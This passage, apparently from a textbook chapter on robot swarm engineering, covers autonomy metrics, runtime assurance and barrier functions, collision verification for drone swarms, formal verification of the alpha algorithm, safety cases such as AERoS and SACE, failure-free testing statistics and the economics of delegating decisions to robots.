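Loud noise prevented almost three quarters of the deaths when the threshold was 0.2, but at 0.6 slightly more hens died than with no control. This is probably because the noise came when the cluster was already tight, and hens in the middle cannot escape until those around them have moved. Moderate noise saved fewer hens in the best case but did less harm when the threshold was wrong, so an engineer who is unsure of the right threshold may do better with a milder intervention.

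Richter also let the controller learn which noise to make, if any, using hen deaths as feedback. With 15 options to choose from, it reduced deaths from about 23 to 12 per 1,000 steps over a million steps. With more than 39 options, it did not improve in that time. Such a controller learns from the failures it should prevent, which is acceptable with simulated hens but not with people in a collapsed building. Trying new rules in simulation first reduces this problem, but only as far as the simulation is accurate.

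### Measuring the degree of autonomy

Schmeck and colleagues (2010), in *Adaptivity and Self-organisation in Organic Computing Systems*, proposed a degree of autonomy that compares a system's control over itself with the user's control over it. The 2008 lecture gives the formula

α = (Vᵢ − Vₑ) / Vᵢ

where Vᵢ is the logarithm of the number of internal configurations of the system, and Vₑ is the logarithm of the number of settings available to the user.

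Ten robots, each with 16 possible settings, have 16¹⁰ = 2⁴⁰ possible configurations together, so Vᵢ is 40 bits. If the operator can only choose one of 16 missions, Vₑ is 4 bits and α is 0.9. At α = 1 the operator can set nothing, which the lecture describes as undesirable because it rules out outside control.

A dynamic version counts the control actions that actually occur:

β = ∫(vᵢ − vₑ) dt / ∫vᵢ dt

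Here vᵢ and vₑ are the bits of internal and external control at each moment. If the internal controller sends the robots 10,000 bits of commands in an hour and the operator sends 200, β is 0.98. In Schmeck's lecture, self-organisation counts as controlled when the static degree is low and the dynamic degree is high, meaning that people could intervene in many things but seldom do.

These measures count choices without weighing their importance. Adding a stop button to the ten robots doubles the number of settings the operator can choose, which lowers α only from 0.9 to 0.875, although the button may matter more for safety than all 16 missions together. The measures also count the observer/controller as part of the system, and Tomforde and colleagues likewise make it responsible for the internal share of control. A swarm whose controller dictates every movement could therefore score as fully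 autonomous. The degree of autonomy indicates how much control the user has handed over, but not whether the robots use it well.

### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance has the narrower aim of keeping a robot out of harmful states. It has four parts:

- The complex controller does the work. It may be a learned network or a self-organising process that nobody can fully verify.
- The monitor compares the robot's measured state with a safety limit.
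- The switching condition determines when control passes to the backup.
- The trusted backup is simple enough for engineers to verify. For a wheeled robot, it might only brake and stay still.

The Simplex architecture, an early version of this idea, protects a complex controller with a simple verified one. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (Borghoff, Bottoni and colleagues, 2026) notes that engineers have since used the idea in robotics and included it in a standard for unmanned aircraft.

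The backup must still be able to succeed when it takes over, so the switch has to come well before the robot reaches the limit. Suppose a robot moves at 1 m/s, its brakes respond after 0.2 seconds, and it then slows by 0.5 m/s every second. The distance it needs is

speed × delay + speed² / (2 × braking) = 1 × 0.2 + 1² / (2 × 0.5) = 1.2 metres

If the monitor waits until an obstacle is one metre away, the robot hits it even though the backup works perfectly. In practice the monitor must switch to the backup while the obstacle is still more than 1.2 metres away. If it checks the distance only every 0.1 seconds, it may react 0.1 metres late, and if its sensor can be wrong by another 0.1 metres, it must switch at 1.4 metres. Doubling the speed raises the basic stopping distance to 4.4 metres, because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

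The calculation also assumes a dry floor. If water halves the braking, the robot needs 2.2 metres to stop, and one that switches at 1.2 metres hits the obstacle at about 0.7 m/s.

### Barrier functions

An abrupt switch interrupts whatever the complex controller was doing. A barrier function allows a gentler kind of intervention, in which a filter changes the controller's commands only as much as safety requires. The function h(x) gives every state x a margin, which is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The barrier condition is that in every safe state, the robot has at least one possible command u for which

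dh/dt ≥ −γ h(x)

The left side is the rate at which the margin changes under that command, and γ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the maximum rate falls as the margin gets smaller, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all. A robot that starts in a safe state and always obeys the condition therefore stays in safe states, whatever its controller proposes.

For the braking robot, let s be the distance that will remain when a command takes effect, 0.2 seconds from now, and let v be the speed at that moment. A suitable margin is s minus the braking distance:

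h = s − v² / (2 × 0.5) = s − v²

With γ = 1 per second, the condition permits the following at a speed of 1 m/s:

| Distance to the obstacle now | Margin h | Permitted commands |
|---|---|---|
| 3.2 m | 2.0 m | Accelerate by up to 0.5 m/s² |
| 2.2 m | 1.0 m | Keep the same speed or slow down |
| 1.7 m | 0.5 m | Brake by at least 0.25 m/s² |
| 1.2 m | 0 | Brake by the full 0.5 m/s² |

The last row is the stopping distance given earlier. But a robot that had obeyed the condition all along would have slowed down by then, so it would not need an emergency stop. With a larger γ, it could keep its speed for longer but would then have to brake harder.

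The filter provides the guarantee that the formula with the weight λ could not. It blocks any command that breaks the condition, however large a reward the robot's value system attaches to reaching the next joint. The guarantee holds only if the brakes, the delay and the sensors are as good as the engineers assumed, and if a permitted command always exists. For example, a car on a steep icy slope may have no command that keeps its margin from shrinking.

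### Checking for collisions in a group

Robots that brake correctly for fixed obstacles can still hit one another, because the safe distance for each depends on what the others do. Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026), in *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, tested a solution outdoors on a swarm of eight small drones.

Every half second, each drone calculates its reachable set, a box meant to contain every position and velocity it could have during the next four seconds. The calculation starts from the drone's current trajectory and allows for GPS errors. The drone broadcasts the box by radio, and any drone that receives it checks for an overlap with its own. If the boxes do not overlap, the two drones should not collide during those four seconds. If they overlap, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

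The check needs no central computer and works regardless of how the swarm's controller chose the movements, but it relies on a simple model of motion. A drone that swerved sharply could leave its box before it had broadcast a new one, which is a concern for swarms whose members may change course unexpectedly.

The trials comprised 140 outdoor flights by individual drones and included six swarm flights of eight drones each. While the drones were tracking a target on the ground, the ground station ordered them all to the same point and altitude, to imitate a faulty command from the swarm's controller. The system detected all 140 forced collisions an average of 3.2 seconds in advance, and the drones avoided every one.

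Drones on the same flight share wind and radio conditions, so this is weaker evidence than 140 independent trials would be. It is still unusually good for this field. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 papers presenting new swarm methods and found that only 8% included outdoor experiments and only 1% used more than three drones.

The radio set the main limits. Calculating a box took about 0.005 seconds, but delivering it usually took between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds. The slowest message in the second round of trials took almost 2.8 seconds, which left 1.2 seconds of the four-second forecast. About 40% of messages never arrived. Phillips and colleagues reason that if a drone sends five messages in a row, the chance that at least one arrives is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. Five messages sent half a second apart fit within the forecast. But the calculation assumes that messages are lost independently,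 and a hill or a jammer could block all five.

The method's processing is fast enough to handle 3,968 drones, but the radio network would be overloaded long before that. The monitor also missed its deadline at first. Phillips and colleagues had allowed 0.005 seconds for calculating a box, but the program took up to 0.016 seconds because it started another round of refinement whenever any time remained. They fixed this by having the program estimate beforehand how long the next round would take.

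### A safeguard outside the software

A software monitor can fail along with the software it guards. Steghöfer and colleagues point out that claims about a program's correctness implicitly depend on the hardware and other software it runs on, a dependence they call infrastructure trust. An attacker who takes over the robot's computer may also be able to switch off the monitor.

Borghoff and colleagues therefore propose placing the last safeguard outside the digital system. Each vehicle would carry an analog circuit, which works directly with voltages and runs no program. Separate channels would respond to excessive thrust, dangerous tilt, nearby obstacles or overheating, and any channel could block or limit a command before it reached the motors.

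They have tested the logic of this design only in simulation, using a software model of the circuit. The simulation had two drones and a ground vehicle guarding a stretch of coast. In one test, a corrupted control program flew a drone towards a building. When that same program had to carry out the safeguard's veto, it did not do so, and the drone hit the building at almost 5 m/s in all ten runs. When the only change was that a separate gate between the program and the autopilot carried out the veto, the drone stopped about six metres from the building in all ten runs.

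Even ten runs without a failure would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of up to about 28%. A simulation on one computer also cannot show that a circuit would keep working if that computer were corrupted. But the experiment does show that a veto is useless if the component it restrains has to carry it out.

The thresholds in these tests followed the same reasoning as the braking example. By default, the safeguard blocked movement within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. But a drone flying at 5 m/s came to rest about four metres after crossing the threshold, so Borghoff and colleagues raised it to ten metres.

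The software model had a weakness that the analog channels would not have. It checked whether sensor readings were out of date by comparing them with a clock. When the experimenters held the clock at zero, the safeguard grounded a healthy drone. When they froze the clock at a plausible time and the sensors stopped sending data, the safeguard kept treating the last readings as current.

The safeguard also restricts only actions, not goals. In another test, a forged mission sent a drone towards a building. The safeguard stopped the drone before it hit the building, but the drone had already left its post to pursue a goal that no authorised person had given it.

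### How bounds fail

In an early version of the coastal simulation, the two drones collided while the safeguard was working as designed. Each time the sensors confirmed the intruder's position, the software renewed the mission and assigned it to the nearest drone. As the intruder moved, the nearest drone changed, so both ended up chasing the same target. The specification had omitted the requirement that repeated missions against one target go to the same drone. Borghoff and colleagues discovered this requirement only by running the system.

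The safeguard's distance limit did not prevent the collision because each drone's distance sensor was a single beam pointing forwards. The drones approached each other from above, below and the side, outside both beams. After the impact, the tilt channel did respond, but it could only order the drone to hold its position, which cannot right a drone that has turned over.

Braking or holding still is the usual backup because it is simple, but it is not always safe. A hovering drone drains its battery, and an underwater robot that stops its propellers drifts with the current. The problem is worse under ice and in space, as later sections describe. If a robot cannot stop safely, its trusted backup has to be a more complicated manoeuvre, such as returning to the surface, and this is harder to verify.

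A group can also cause harm while every robot in it obeys its own limits. Suppose one of the two shelters stands on a platform that can bear six robots. Each robot keeps to its speed limit, avoids its neighbours and stops where its rules allow, yet eight of them gather and the platform gives way. The platform's limit was on the number of robots, which none of them measured. An observer that counts the robots could prevent this, which is one reason to combine an observer/controller with separate monitors on each robot. But a central observer can lose contact with the swarm, and if the robots count one another by radio, they face the same delays and lost messages as the drones.

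Bounds can also be so tight that they remove the benefit of self-organisation. A monitor that shut down the simulated hexapod whenever a leg jammed would have protected its motors, but it would also have prevented the robot from switching to a tripod gait when its front legs got stuck. Engineers can look for this problem by recording each intervention and replaying the situation in simulation without the monitor, to see how often the intervention prevented harm.

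The size of the boxes determines how freely the drones can move. Phillips and colleagues show that a hurried calculation produces larger boxes, which can overlap and set off an alarm when more careful ones would not. Even an accurate box is large at high speed. At 10 m/s a drone covers 40 metres in four seconds, so two drones flying straight at each other would brake while still more than 80 metres apart. The whole test area was equal in area to a square about 88 metres wide. A shorter forecast would let the drones fly closer together, but it would leave less time to brake and fewer chances for a message to get through. A better radio would ease this trade-off, but Phillips and colleagues rejected the more capable models because their power use would have severely shortened the flights.

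## What proof, testing and safety cases can show

A monitor can stop a drone before it hits a building, but operators still need evidence that the monitor works and that the swarm will do its job. Engineers can look for this evidence by proving that a model of the robots always meets a requirement, or by testing the robots in simulation or in reality. They can then set out the results in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. All of this depends on stating the requirement precisely.

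### A swarm requirement in temporal logic

*On Formal Specification of Emergent Behaviours in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Winfield, Sa and colleagues, 2005) proposed writing such requirements in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. Its example was the alpha algorithm, which uses short-range radio to keep a group of robots together. Each robot drives forward as long as it can hear at least α others. If it hears fewer, which suggests it is leaving the swarm, it turns round. When it regains contact, it turns left or right at random, which keeps the swarm from clumping together.

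These rules concern single robots, so whether the group stays together is a question about emergent behaviour. The requirement for robot i is

□◇ connected(i)

In the formula □◇ connected(i), the box means "at every moment from now on" and the diamond means "at that moment or a later one". Robot i may therefore lose contact with the others, but it always regains it eventually. Reversing the symbols gives ◇□ connected(i), which means that from some moment on the robot never loses contact again. "The robots stay connected" could mean either, and a swarm might meet the first requirement but not the second.

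No test can settle whether a swarm meets the first requirement, because a robot that has been out of contact for an hour may still come back, and one that has always come back may not do so next time. Engineers therefore have to reason about runs that never end.

### Checking every run of a small swarm

A model checker is a program that checks every possible run of a simplified model against a requirement and, if any run violates it, outputs an example. In *Towards Temporal Verification of Swarm Robotic Systems*, Dixon, Winfield and colleagues used one on the alpha algorithm with α = 1. Their model robots moved one square at a time on a small grid and could detect others in the eight surrounding squares. The grid wrapped round, so a robot that left at the top reappeared at the bottom.

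The requirement held in every run with two robots moving at the same time, but failed with three. In one failing run, two robots head north together while the third, which starts beside them, heads south. The third loses contact after one step and turns round, but all three move at the same speed, so it stays two rows behind forever. The two in front are still in contact with each other, and with α = 1 that is enough to keep them from turning back. Researchers already knew of this weakness, and an improved algorithm existed. The model checker confirmed the weakness by finding an endless loop, but the result does not show how often a real swarm would lose a robot this way.

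This method is difficult to use because there are so many states. On a five-by-five grid, each robot can be in any of 25 positions, face four directions and be in one of two modes (moving normally or trying to rejoin the swarm), so it has 200 possible states. Any state of one robot can occur with any state of the others, so r robots on an n-by-n grid have about (n × n × 4 × 2)ʳ combined states.

| Robots on a five-by-five grid | Combined states |
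|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 8 million |
| 4 | 1.6 billion |
| 10 | about 10²³ |
| 40 | about 10⁹² |

Forty robots is a typical size for simulations of this algorithm, but each extra robot multiplies the work by 200, so a faster computer helps little. Antuña, Araiza-Illan and colleagues (2015) reduced the number of states by recording positions relative to a reference point. If that point is one of the robots, its own 25 possible positions no longer need to be recorded. This cuts the states for three robots from 8 million to 320,000, but adding a fourth robot still multiplies the total by 200.

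A more powerful approach is to look for a cutoff, a swarm size whose result holds for every larger swarm. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2015), in *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms*, found that the cutoff for their model of the alpha algorithm was three robots. The requirement they checked fails with three robots, so it also fails with 40 or 4,000. Checking seven robots directly took too long for their program to finish. But their model left out collision avoidance, and some swarms have no cutoff.

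A proof also depends on how the model treats time. When Dixon and colleagues modelled the robots as taking turns, or as moving at unequal rates, the requirement failed even with two robots. They had expected unequal rates to be the most realistic choice, because no two real robots run at exactly the same speed, but that version of the model allowed one robot to take hundreds of steps while another waited. They chose simultaneous movement because real robots check their connections several times per step and so react at almost the same moment. This judgement is reasonable, but the positive result for two robots depends on it. *Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (2025) describes a way to avoid the problem by designing the robots' interactions so that no faulty collective state can arise, whatever the timing.

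A correct proof can still fail to establish what the designer wants if the requirement is too weak. Four robots that split into two pairs and drive off in opposite directions would meet the requirement, because each robot still has a neighbour. A designer who wanted a single swarm would have to write a stronger formula.

### Comparing models, simulations and real robots

Studying the same swarm by several methods can reveal whether a model leaves out something important. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024) did this in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms* with five robots that fetched items in a cloakroom. The robots wandered at random around an arena 3.7 metres square, looking for three carriers to pick up and take to a delivery area. No robot was supposed to enter a red zone in front of the fire exit, and no more than one at a time was supposed to enter an amber zone around it.

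The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator, ten in a detailed one and five with real robots. Each trial lasted 200 seconds. The detailed simulator included friction and collisions and used the same code as the robots. The researchers built formal models from the simulation data and examined them with a probabilistic model checker, a program that also calculates how likely an event is.

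All the methods agreed that robots entered the red zone. They did not agree on how long robots spent near the exit.

| Average time per 200-second trial | Detailed simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 s | 73 s |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 s | 44 s |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 s | 80 s |

The disagreement matters if a requirement allows some tolerance. If the rule had let robots crowd the amber zone for up to 20 seconds per trial, the swarm would have passed in simulation and failed in the physical trials. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute the differences to the robots' random movements and to small inaccuracies that build up during a trial. With only five physical trials, they could not tell how much was due to chance, and they considered it too expensive to run enough. The tracking cameras also lost track of the robots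 at times, once for almost 23 seconds.

The agreement is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the formal models came from the simulation data and so could not have revealed an error in the simulators. The question was also easy, since the red zone covers about 11% of the floor and the robots were not programmed to avoid it. If five robots were spread evenly over the arena, at least one would be in the zone nearly half the time. A redesigned swarm that passes in simulation would test the approach better. For the redesign, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest placing a radio beacon at the exit and programming the robots to keep away from it.

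The comparison helped improve the design. The model checker showed that the simulated robots spent more time avoiding one another than working, so the swarm might stay busy without getting anything done. The verification engineers also noticed that the first simulation had no separate state for dropping off an item, and the designers added one. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists extending this kind of cross-checking beyond narrowly defined tasks as an open problem.

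### A safety case for the cloakroom

A cloakroom swarm can block an exit even if every robot in it works properly. Existing standards for service and industrial robots deal with the individual machine and do not cover hazards of this kind. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023), in *AERoS*, therefore set out a process for assuring the safety of emergent behaviour in swarms, using a cloakroom at events with 50 to 10,000 guests as their example. It has six stages:

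1. Scope and hazards. The developers describe the cloakroom, the robots and the behaviour they want. They list hazards at the level of the whole swarm, such as blocked paths, and trace how one robot's failure could spread through its neighbours and cause them.
2. Requirements. They turn the hazards into measurable limits, both for normal operation and for operation with faults. For example, the swarm may have one high-impact collision in a day without faults and two in a day with them. A robot within three metres of a guest must travel at less than 0.25 m/s.
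3. Data. They decide what each robot can know and what the tests must cover. Robots can exchange data only within five metres. Tests must include sloping floors and communication failures, and a box counts as delivered only when all four of its feet are in the delivery zone and no robot is touching it.
4. Design. They choose rules for the individual robots, by hand, by imitating nature or by artificial evolution, and test whether the swarm does its job. To limit collisions, they might lower the top speed or add a camera.
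5. Verification. They match the method to the requirement. A robot with a faulty wheel is easier to study in simulation or in the laboratory than in a formal model, while a probabilistic model is well suited to estimating how long robots stand still.
6. Deployment. They put the behaviour on the real robots and record where they expect reality to differ from the tests. They then try the swarm in a storage area where it cannot obstruct the emergency services, with a way to shut down every robot at once.

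After each stage, the developers write the corresponding part of the safety case. If a later stage reveals a problem, they can go back to an earlier one. The trials with five robots, for example, showed that the design did not keep the fire exit clear.

Some of the requirements show how hard it is to choose good numbers. One limits the share of robots standing still outside the delivery area to 10%. This allows up to ten stationary robots in a swarm of 100, but in a swarm of five a single one exceeds the limit. Another requirement allows high-impact collisions to increase by only 0.1% when a tenth of the swarm loses communication. If the normal rate is one collision a day, that is one extra collision in 1,000 days. Engineers would have to observe the swarm for millions of days to distinguish such a small increase from chance. They could simulate that many, but the simulator would have to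 reproduce collisions very accurately.

Abeywickrama and Wilson had a safety expert review the requirements and checked all but one of them in a simulation of a laboratory four metres square, far smaller than a cloakroom for thousands of guests. The requirement they did not check in simulation was that the swarm operate only where people carry devices that reveal their location to the robots. The process does not cover robots that learn individually, and in 2023 its developers had not yet applied all of it to any swarm.

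### What SACE adds for complex environments

Engineers can describe a cloakroom fairly completely, but not a city street or a stretch of seabed. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) address this difficulty with an eight-stage process in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. Developers first write an operational domain model, which describes the conditions in which they intend to show that the robot is safe. It serves much the same purpose as an operating envelope.

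It is hard to choose how much detail a model should include. If the model for an office robot includes only "walls", developers may overlook that some sensors cannot detect a translucent one. If the model for a driverless bus includes only "people", it leaves out differences between children and adults that affect safety. Too much detail produces more combinations than anyone can analyse. Hawkins and colleagues accept that in an open environment developers will miss some dangerous situations, even within the domain they have described, so they want robots to be able to adapt safely to unanticipated events.

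SACE's largest addition to the usual safety case is a separate argument about what happens outside the operating domain. Suppose the developers of the pipeline robot have shown that it is safe in currents of up to half a metre per second. Under SACE, they must also show three things for which tests in calm water provide no evidence: that the robot can recognise a stronger current, that it can switch safely to another way of operating, and that what it does then keeps the risk as low as possible.

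SACE covers the period before a robot enters service and does not address the additional risks of several robots working together. It also takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given. AERoS covers robots working together but leaves out learning. Developers of a robot team that keeps learning in the open sea could use parts of both, but would have to build much of the safety argument themselves.

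### How many hours of testing are enough

Developers often want to support a safety case with a record of failure-free operation. Suppose a robot fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). If engineers observe no failures in n hours, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The highest rate that remains possible is the solution of

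e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln(20) / n ≈ 3 / n

After 300 failure-free hours, the engineers can therefore claim a rate below about one failure in 100 hours. When a failure could kill many people, engineers seek a rate on the order of one in 100 million hours, and they need 300 million failure-free hours to show that the rate is below that. That is about 34,000 years of continuous operation for one robot, or 34 years for a fleet of 1,000. By the same rule, even if the 140 avoided collisions in the outdoor drone flights had been independent, they would show only that the system fails in fewer than about 2% of such encounters.

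A single failure during the test raises the bound to about 4.7/n. The engineers would also have to fix the fault, and then they would be testing different software. Littlewood and Wright examine how much failure-free testing to require after such a repair. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that life-critical software would need an impractically large amount of testing, even when several separately written programs back one another up. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* cites other researchers who also hold that nobody can confirm such extreme reliability numerically.

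Swarms are also harder to test because some failures occur only when robots work together. Ten robots working together for an hour accumulate ten robot-hours, but only one swarm-hour. All ten robot-hours count as evidence about how often motors burn out, while only the one swarm-hour counts as evidence about how often robots crowd in front of an exit. Testing robots one at a time, even for 34,000 years, would provide no evidence about such crowding.

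The calculation assumes that λ stays the same. As *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* explains, the software must be identical throughout, the operating conditions must match the intended use, and the testers must notice every failure. A robot that learns breaks the first condition. Suppose 1,000 robots work round the clock and receive a shared update from their combined experience every night. Each version accumulates only 24,000 hours, so the engineers cannot claim better than about one failure in 8,000 hours. If each robot learns separately, each version accumulates only 24 hours, and they cannot claim better than about one failure in eight hours.

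Old experience still has some value, since an update may change very little. But to rely on it, engineers need an argument, beyond the count of hours, that the update cannot have made the robot more dangerous. They could instead freeze the controller, as Der and Martius did with their simulated hexapod, and start counting again. They could also test the learning process by letting many robots learn from scratch and recording how often the results are unsafe. The resulting failure rate would apply to later robots only if they learn in similar conditions.

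A change in environment can have the same effect even if the robot stays the same. Suppose the pipeline robot fails once in a million hours in calm water and once in 1,000 hours in a strong current. At a site where strong currents make up 1% of its working time, its overall failure rate is about one in 91,000 hours. At a site where they make up 30%, the rate is about one in 3,300 hours, which is 27 times as high.

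### Are swarms reliable because robots are replaceable?

Many researchers have argued that swarms need less of this evidence because losing a few robots hardly matters. Winfield and Nembrini observed in *Safety in Numbers* that papers on swarms often claim this robustness but less often support it with analysis. If a swarm of N robots failed only when every robot had failed, and each failed independently with probability p, the swarm would fail with probability pᴺ. For ten robots with p = 0.5, this is less than one in 1,000.

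Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, tested the belief with ten small wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could sense whether the beacon's light reached it, but not which direction the light came from. Robots in the light kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow, and this difference made the group drift towards the beacon. The effect needed at least five robots, so the swarm could fail with four robots still working.

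The researchers then disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind. They also calculated how long this would take if a failed robot did not slow the group.

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| None (for comparison) | 328 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s |
| One robot with dead motors but working signals | 879 s |
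| Two robots with dead motors but working signals | 1,279 s, and the swarm reached the beacon in only 6 of 10 runs |

A robot that cannot move but still sends out signals attracts the others and holds the swarm in place, and healthy robots sometimes stayed behind with it. A robot that has failed completely is only an obstacle. Partial failure was therefore much worse than complete failure, the opposite of what the idea of replaceable robots suggests.

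Adding robots makes this worse. A larger swarm is wider, so it has further to travel before it is clear of the failed robot, and it also moves more slowly. Its diameter grows with √N and its speed falls with 1/√N, so the time it needs to free itself grows in proportion to N. From the 879 seconds for ten robots, Bjerknes and Winfield estimated about 88 seconds per robot in the swarm. They assumed that each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, a figure from an earlier study of other robots, and that the swarm can free itself as long as at least 90% of its robots work. The chance that enough robots survive is then

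R = Σ C(N, i) · sⁱ · (1 − s)^(N−i), summed from i = 0.9N to N

where s = e^(−88N / 28,800) is the chance that one robot keeps working while the swarm frees itself, 28,800 is eight hours in seconds, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. The formula gives these values:

| Robots | Time to get free | Expected failures in that time | Failures it can tolerate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
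| 10 | 15 min | 0.3 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 29 min | 1.2 | 2 | 0.89 |
| 40 | 59 min | 4.6 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 2 h 27 min | 26 | 10 | close to 0 |

The number of failures the swarm can tolerate grows with the number of robots, N, but the expected number of failures at first grows almost as fast as N², because more robots are at risk for longer. More reliable robots postpone the problem to larger swarms. If they run for an average of 24 hours before failing instead of eight, a swarm of 70 is about as reliable as a swarm of 20 was before.

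These figures are rough because the 90% threshold comes from experiments with ten robots, nobody tested it on 40, and the model treats every failure as the worst kind. Bjerknes and Winfield also limit their general conclusion to tasks that need several robots to interact, which would exclude a search in which each robot could work alone. But a single counterexample is enough to show that swarms are not automatically reliable.

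Bjerknes and Winfield propose giving robots a kind of immune system that detects and isolates faulty neighbours. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) describes robots that go for service when their performance begins to decline, before they fail. Engineers have to choose the level at which a robot counts as faulty. Setting it too strictly loses working time to unnecessary repairs, while setting it too loosely may leave a failing robot in place to hold back the swarm. The method suits gradual wear, such as a motor that slowly weakens, but gives no warning of a cable that snaps.

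### Matching decisions to the evidence

Once designers have proved something about a robot, they can leave it any choice that the proof does not depend on. If engineers prove that a cloakroom robot can always stop before it touches a guest, whatever route it takes, they can let it choose its own route. While the robot is working, they still have to check the proof's assumptions, such as a dry floor and sound brakes. The proof for the alpha algorithm would justify trusting two robots, but not three, to stay in contact by themselves.

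Simulations help a designer reject bad designs and choose which ones to build. The cloakroom comparison shows that simulated estimates of how often something happens can be very wrong. Success in simulation therefore justifies letting the robots organise themselves in a closed storeroom, where a failure has minor consequences, but not yet among guests.

Physical trials and operating hours can support delegating a decision if people could tolerate failures at the rate the data can't rule out. With 300 failure-free hours, the designer might let the swarm decide which jacket to fetch first, since one late jacket in 100 hours does no harm. One blocked fire exit in 100 hours would be unacceptable, so the designer could put a low barrier around the exit, which takes that decision away from the swarm and needs much less evidence.

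None of this evidence supports letting a robot choose its own goals. Proofs, simulations and trials all check a robot's behaviour against requirements that people wrote for a particular job. If the robot could switch to another job, those requirements might no longer cover the harm it could do.

A safety case justifies delegation only for the use, site and software version it describes. Developers who want a swarm to keep adapting therefore need to base the case on limits that hold whatever the swarm does. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes this approach for search-and-rescue drones, whose operators need official authorisation. The architecture separates the unverified swarm logic from the flight controls and places runtime assurance between them. The drones can then decide among themselves how to divide the search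 area, while the safety argument rests mainly on the parts engineers can verify.

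## Deciding how much to leave to the robot

Before letting a robot decide, the operator has to consider how reliable it is and weigh the harm a failure could cause against the burden of involving a person, who may not do any better.

### Trust as a set of beliefs

*Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2000) describes trust as a set of beliefs that can lead to a decision to delegate. The operator must believe that the robot can do the task (competence), that it will actually do it (dependability), and that relying on it is necessary, or at least better than not relying on it. Dependability between people includes good intentions and persistence, but a robot is dependable if it does what it is capable of every time.

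Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate a degree of trust by multiplying three numbers between 0 and 1:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × performance

The numbers are how sure the operator is that conditions will allow the task to succeed, that the robot can do it, and that it will do it. Suppose a fallen cable lies across the pipeline robot's route. The operator is 99% sure that the current is weak enough for the robot to pass under the cable, 99.5% sure that the robot can steer through the gap, and 99.5% sure that it will do so rather than switch to another behaviour. The product is about 98%.

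A single figure of 98% would not show where the doubt lies or how to reduce it. An operator worried about the current can wait for the tide to turn, but doubts about the steering call for a better sonar or more training runs. However, the multiplication assumes that the three beliefs are independent, which may not be true of a self-organising robot, because a strong current can both narrow the margin for error and push the robot into a different pattern of movement.

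Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two kinds of over-confidence. Some people overestimate a robot, while others judge it correctly but accept too much risk. More testing can correct only the first mistake.

### A numerical choice

Suppose that passing under the cable and finishing the inspection is worth 5, in thousands of euros, and that getting tangled costs 100. The robot can also surface and send a picture to an operator, who then guides it through. That costs 3 in ship time and, for now, guarantees success, so asking is worth 5 − 3 = 2. If the robot succeeds with probability p when it acts alone, delegating is worth

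5p − 100(1 − p)

At 98% reliability, delegating is worth 4.9 − 2 = 2.9, so the owner should let the robot decide. If the loss from a tangle is 200, delegating is worth only 4.9 − 4 = 0.9, and asking is better, even though the robot is just as reliable.

| Reliability | Delegating, if failure loses 100 | Delegating, if failure loses 200 | Asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −5.5 | −15.5 | 2 |
| 95% | −0.25 | −5.25 | 2 |
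| 98% | 2.9 | 0.9 | 2 |
| 99% | 3.95 | 2.95 | 2 |

Delegating is better than asking when the chance of failure, multiplied by the difference in value between success and failure, is less than the value lost by asking, which is 3 here. If failure means a loss of 100, that difference is 105, so the robot may fail in at most 3/105 of cases, or about 2.9%. If the loss is 200, the limit is about 1.5%.

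Castelfranchi and Falcone add a threshold for acceptable damage. If a failure would do more damage than this, a person may refuse to delegate however unlikely the failure is. If a mistake would cost 10,000 and the robot were 99.99% reliable, delegating would be worth about 4, so the calculation would favour it. Refusing can still be sensible, because the result depends on the reliability figure, and tests can seldom establish one like 99.99%.

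### When the reliability is uncertain

For an emergent system, an owner may know only that reliability lies somewhere between 90% and 99%. If 98% seems most likely, the true figure could be up to eight points lower but only one point higher. If the likelihood rises steadily from 90% to a peak at 98% and then falls steadily to 99%, the average reliability is about 95.7%. Delegating is then worth 0.45, so the owner should ask, even though the 98% estimate favoured delegating.

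For one decision, only the robot's average reliability matters, but over many decisions the range of possible reliabilities matters too. If a robot is known to be 98% reliable, it will fail about 20 times in 1,000 crossings, and rarely fewer than 11 or more than 29. If its reliability could be anywhere from 90% to 99%, the expected number of failures ranges from 10 to 100. The owner might gain almost €4 million or lose €5.5 million, whereas asking every time would have earned €2 million. Buying more robots of the same model does not spread this risk, because they all share the same unknown weakness.

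The range also shows what better evidence is worth. If 90% and 99% are equally likely, an owner who cannot tell which is true should always ask, which earns 2 per crossing. An owner who finds out first can delegate if the figure is 99% and ask if it is 90%, which earns 2.975 on average. Over 1,000 crossings, the information is worth up to €975,000. Castelfranchi and Falcone's general rule is that an operator should stop gathering evidence when further evidence would cost more than it adds to the decision.

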